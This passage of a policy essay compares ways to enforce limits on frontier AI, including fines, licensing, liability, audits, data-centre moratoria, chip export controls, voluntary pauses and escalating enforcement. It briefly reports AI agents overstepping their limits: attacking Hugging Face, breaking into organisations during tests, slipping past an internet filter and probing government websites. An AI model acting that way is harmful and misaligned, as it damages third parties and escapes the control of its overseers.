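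ASI could be dangerous in both ways Bostrom describes. If dangerous weights could run on cheap machines, a few reckless people might cause a disaster, and if states raced to build ASI, each might take risks they would all prefer to avoid. His argument therefore supports giving governments the power to enforce a ban if ASI is as dangerous as its critics fear.

The objection is that such enforcement could itself cause a permanent disaster. Dictatorships have usually ended through rebellion, a leader's death or defeat by other countries. A world government that watched everyone could crush a rebellion before it began, and would have no foreign enemies. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That is one person's guess, but it equals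 the median estimate for an AI catastrophe in the 2023 survey, so anyone who takes low probabilities of extinction seriously should also be concerned about this danger.

For now, inspectors could enforce a ban on ASI by watching the large buildings that house the thousands of specialised chips needed for frontier training. They could leave almost everyone else alone, with no need for cameras in people's homes. That may change as training takes less compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability kept falling by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the level at which MIRI's proposed ban begins, would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep without monitoring could then train it in about a week.

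Governments would then have to watch much smaller computers or restrict research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Restricting research would protect privacy better, but officials would have to decide which ideas scientists may study and publish. It would also be harder to tell when the restrictions were no longer needed, because the scientists best placed to judge might not be free to do the research.

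## How force compares with fines, licences, liability and chip controls

Fines, licences, liability for harm, compulsory audits, limits on building data centres and controls on chip sales are all milder than force. Few governments have used any of them on frontier AI for long, so much of the evidence about them comes from other industries.

### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a large developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. American states cap fines at fixed sums instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. A bill in Congress would bring all three states' rules under federal law, according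 to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

These sums are tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), or about $184 million a day. The table shows how long the company took to bring in the amount of each fine at that rate. The federal figures come from Legisletter's summary of Senator Hawley's bill S. 2938, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*; a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026); and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

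| Law or proposal | Fine | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $3 million for a repeated violation | 23 minutes |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | At least $1 million a day | 8 minutes |
| House discussion draft | Up to $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Up to $2 million a day | 16 minutes |
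| The same, for defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day | 2.6 hours |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 turnover | Up to about $138 million | 18 hours |

A daily fine grows for as long as the company refuses to comply, but a year of fines at $1 million a day equals only two days of its revenue. The $1 million in S. 2938 is a minimum, so a court could impose much more.

### Whether 3 per cent would deter a leading developer

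Anthropic's recent accounts make it possible to try Becker's comparison of expected penalty and gain with real revenue figures.

The maximum fine of about $138 million in the table is based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. A fine imposed in 2027 would presumably depend on 2026 revenue, which was $33.24 billion in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's, the 2026 total would be about $50.2 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

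Suppose the company skips a required safety test and releases a model three months early. The early release raises its revenue by 10 per cent for one quarter, or about $1.7 billion. Compute and infrastructure took 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the company might keep $764 million of the extra revenue. If it thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of paying the maximum fine, its expected fine is only $377 million.

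| Assumed benefit of a three-month lead | Gain | Expected fine at a 25% chance | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% more revenue for a quarter | $382 million | $377 million | Just over 25% |
| 10% more revenue for a quarter | $764 million | $377 million | 51% |
| 20% more revenue for a quarter | $1.53 billion | $377 million | Over 100% |
| 1% rise in the company's value | $15 billion | $377 million | Over 100% |

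The last row uses the valuation of around $1.5 trillion from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A 1 per cent rise is small for an AI company, since Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price.

Only the 2025 revenue comes from accounts that American rules require a company to have audited before it sells shares. The rules allow unaudited figures for part of a year, such as the third quarter of 2026. The fourth-quarter revenue, the benefit of the lead and the chance of a fine are assumptions. The estimated gain is probably too low, because the compute costs include training that the company would have paid for anyway.

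The calculation also leaves out the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market. If we also assume that Europe provides a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing it for three months would cost the company about as much as the maximum fine. A company that took the Commission seriously would probably fear withdrawal more than a fine. Fines alone would deter the developer in the third row only if the ceiling were about 12 per cent of turnover, assuming the same 25 per cent chance of enforcement. EU competition law already allows fines of up to 10 per cent.

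### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it punishes. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six centres began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at these centres, with no such rise at the four that had no fine. When the six centres dropped the fine, parents kept coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as payment for a service.

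The result is famous, but it comes from ten centres in one city and a very small fine. A 2010 study of Norwegian hospitals by Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues similarly found that patients stayed longer when hospitals could fine local authorities for failing to find them a place elsewhere. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers of a video-rental chain were less likely to return films late after paying a late fee, and that larger fees had more effect. The safest conclusion is that a small fine can replace a sense of duty without deterring anyone, but a large enough fine usually deters.

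Large companies can treat even an enormous fine as a business expense. In July 2019 the press reported that Facebook would pay about $5 billion to settle an American privacy case, roughly 9 per cent of its revenue the year before. Its shares rose the day the news broke, apparently because investors had expected worse.

The daily fines proposed for AI could produce the effect seen in Haifa among a company's staff. An engineer who would refuse to help break a safety law might go along if the company seemed to be just paying a fee of $1 million a day. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by combining the fine with an order to stop. The House draft does this by letting the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

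### Licences and pre-release review

Under a licensing system, a company has to wait for permission, so officials can stop a release without proving that the company broke a rule. The classic success is the US refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, some of them from samples that doctors had given out during trials.

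After Congress tightened drug licensing in 1962, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed most of the fall on the law. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs were of little use. Licensing AI models would raise the same dispute, because people notice the harm from a bad approval much more easily than the benefits lost to a delay.

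The United States has no compulsory review of AI models. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks for a framework under which developers could let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days, and it expressly rules out licensing. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency with too few experts would end up approving models by default.

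S. 2938 would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the Department of Energy their weights and training data for testing, and would bar them from releasing a model without complying. For a company earning $184 million a day, losing the right to sell its newest model would be a far heavier penalty than the bill's minimum fine.

Reviews before release still miss dangers that arise inside the company. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never on sale. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a test. A licence would have to cover training and internal use to prevent an accident like this.

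### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay the people it harms, so officials don't have to predict every danger in advance. In 2025, Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, for $1.5 billion. The settlement was about a third of the company's revenue that year and nearly eleven times the largest fine the EU could have based on that revenue.

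The authors had an unusual advantage because American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove how much money they had lost. With about 500,000 books involved, the total was very large. Liability changed how Anthropic acquires books but did little to slow its growth. The company had to destroy its pirated copies but kept its models, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

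It is harder to sue over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. American federal courts normally require plaintiffs to show that they have been injured or soon will be, so a case like this may fail before a judge considers how dangerous the models are.

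The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in 2024. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, he wants courts to award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The court would add:

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

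This would give developers a reason to fear near misses, but judges and juries would have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about enormously.

Insurers could do some of the estimating, because a company with poor safeguards would pay a higher premium. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, several times that amount. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, the requirement would amount to a ban.

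### Compulsory audits

Audits make breaches more likely to be discovered, though they do not punish anyone by themselves. The House draft would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The government could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be unsafe.

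An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an audit depends on who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

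The House draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but it apparently lets each developer hire its own. Assigning auditors at random would be an easy improvement. The visits are also six months apart, and only 46 days passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face, so an auditor could easily have missed everything. Evaluators who work inside the company all year would have had a better chance of noticing, as long as the staff had to show them the alerts.

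The audit rules moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements increase with the size of the developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to add audits of AI that helps to build new AI. Her Republican co-author on the original bill had not agreed to the changes.

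### Stopping new data centres

Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The ban would last until Congress passed laws to review AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and protect communities near data centres.

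The bill contains no fine or prison term, but it would let the Secretary of Energy demand documents, inspect sites and refuse future permits to companies that disobeyed. Those powers may be enough, because large data centres are hard to hide. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill as introduced in both chambers, with no further progress.

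A moratorium on new data centres would slow frontier AI less than its supporters may hope, because existing ones would keep running. If training methods keep reducing the compute needed by two-thirds a year, a developer with the same chips could do the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. But developers would lose the growth that comes from building larger sites. The computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, which is about elevenfold every two years.

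Companies could also build abroad. S. 4214 tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, which is currently almost every country. The ban would extend the effects of an American moratorium worldwide, but it would also cut off close allies and give them and China a strong reason to make their own chips.

### Export controls as denial

Export controls on chips are the closest a government can get to denial without violence. A Chinese company without enough advanced chips can't train a frontier model. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The controls are strongest at the start of the supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them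 to China.

Chip controls have not fully cut off China's supply. DeepSeek still produced models close to the best American ones, partly by using its chips more efficiently. Smugglers brought more chips into China, and Chinese companies rented others in foreign data centres until the Commerce Department restricted this in November 2026.

Government licences could let more chips into China than smugglers do. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released that month, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, about six times the central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024. None had been shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Members of both parties are trying to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most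 advanced chips.

A government can lift chip controls within days if it reaches an agreement, which makes them useful in negotiations. But it can't undo their side effects as quickly. Chinese companies have spent years developing their own chips because they don't trust American supplies, and every success makes future controls weaker. Export controls also do nothing about superintelligence built in the United States. A government that fears superintelligence regardless of who builds it would need similar limits at home.

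### What companies did without being forced

If developers will stop on their own when AI becomes dangerous, governments may not need to force them. Several developers did stop some of their work in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and it also disclosed these incidents to investors (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

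These pauses are weak evidence that force is unnecessary. Both companies acted after the harm was done, and they alone decided when it was safe to resume. Pausing for a few weeks to repair a faulty test is also a small sacrifice compared with giving up a model.

In late September OpenAI went further and said it would suspend other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date for the pause and promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards.

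Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits. This is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company gave up revenue before the public model could hurt anyone. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few businesses would want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, and it had another advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, to sell in the meantime.

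The companies may have made these decisions partly to avoid harsher government action, so the decisions don't show what companies would do if the law posed no threat. By late September, a senator was investigating OpenAI, federal consumer-protection officials were examining the whole industry, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill.

Stopping for longer would be much more expensive. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The amount due within a year comes to about $190 million a day, which the company would owe even if it trained nothing. Amodei has written that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic will accept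 outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed months of accidents and calls by company heads to slow down. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff objects that companies that put safety first may fall behind those that don't.

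The history of the chemical industry gives Schiff's objection some support. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies promised to improve their safety and environmental standards under a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The White House accord does include outside auditors, but a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty. The accord is evidence that the companies accept the idea of oversight, but it shows very little about how they would behave if oversight became expensive.

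### From a warning to a shutdown

Governments can use both gentle measures and force. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and become more severe only if a company fails to cooperate. They draw the measures as a pyramid, with those used most often at the base. From bottom to top, the measures are advice and persuasion, warning letters, civil fines, criminal charges, suspension of a licence, and permanent loss of the licence, which closes the business. Regulators return to milder measures if the company starts to cooperate.

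The threat of severe measures makes mild ones effective, because a manager who knows that the regulator can close the plant has good reason to answer a warning letter. Starting with mild measures also avoids antagonising companies that would have obeyed anyway, and their cooperation helps inspectors find problems. The theory has influenced regulators in many countries, but the evidence for it is modest. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it in 2009 on companies that Australia's competition regulator had investigated and found only limited support.

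An AI regulator might begin by asking for records, then order an audit, impose daily fines, block a release, stop a particular training run and finally withdraw the company's right to train large models. People who lied or hid evidence could be prosecuted at any stage. The United States has few of the middle steps. In June 2026 the government went almost directly from a private request to an order that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide. A regulator with only extreme powers will either use them too readily or be too afraid of the consequences to use them.

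Moving up the pyramid takes time, and if each of five steps lasts 30 days, a company that starts a 100-day training run at the first step could finish it during the fourth. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach also assumes that the regulator will get another chance, which a disastrous training run might not allow. The regulator should therefore start near the top for a few clearly defined acts, such as training above a legal limit or copying weights to an undeclared site, and at the bottom for late reports and incomplete records.

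Nobody has the authority to run such a pyramid between states. An alliance can move from talks to chip controls, sanctions and sabotage, but its target may see each step as an attack and retaliate.

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence for each measure. "Certainty" means the chance that a measure takes effect when a developer breaks the rules or danger appears.

| Measure | Certainty | Severity | Speed | Reach abroad | Reversibility | Harm to bystanders |
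|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Moderate with inspections, otherwise low | Low for the largest developers | Months to years | Companies that do business in the country | High | Very low |
| Licences and pre-release review | High for public releases, low for internal use | Moderate to high | Weeks to months, before release | Companies that want to sell in the country | High | Low, users wait for new products |
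| Liability and insurance | Moderate for provable harm, very low for extinction | Up to bankruptcy | Usually years after the harm | Companies with assets in the country | High | Low |
| Compulsory audits | Moderate, higher if developers don't choose the auditor | Low alone | Months | Little | High | Very low |
| Data-centre moratorium | High | Moderate | Slow, because existing sites keep running | None without export controls | High | Moderate, through lost jobs and services |
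| Chip export controls | Moderate | High for countries that can't make their own | Months to years | High | High at first, lower once rivals make chips | Moderate, for ordinary buyers and chip makers |
| Voluntary pauses | Low unless something has visibly gone wrong | The company decides | Immediate | None | High | Low |
| Prison | Low to moderate | Very high | Years | People the state can arrest or extradite | Low | Low to moderate |
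| Corporate dissolution | Low, because governments hesitate | Very high | Years | Little | Very low | High, for employees and customers |
| Compulsory shutdown | High for a company within reach, very low for published weights | High | Hours to days | Only through companies at home | High if someone keeps the weights | Moderate to high |
| Secret sabotage | Uncertain | Moderate, often repairable | Weeks to months | High | Moderate | Uncertain |
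| Military strikes | Low against a nuclear power | Very high | Hours once prepared | High | None | Very high, including a risk of war |
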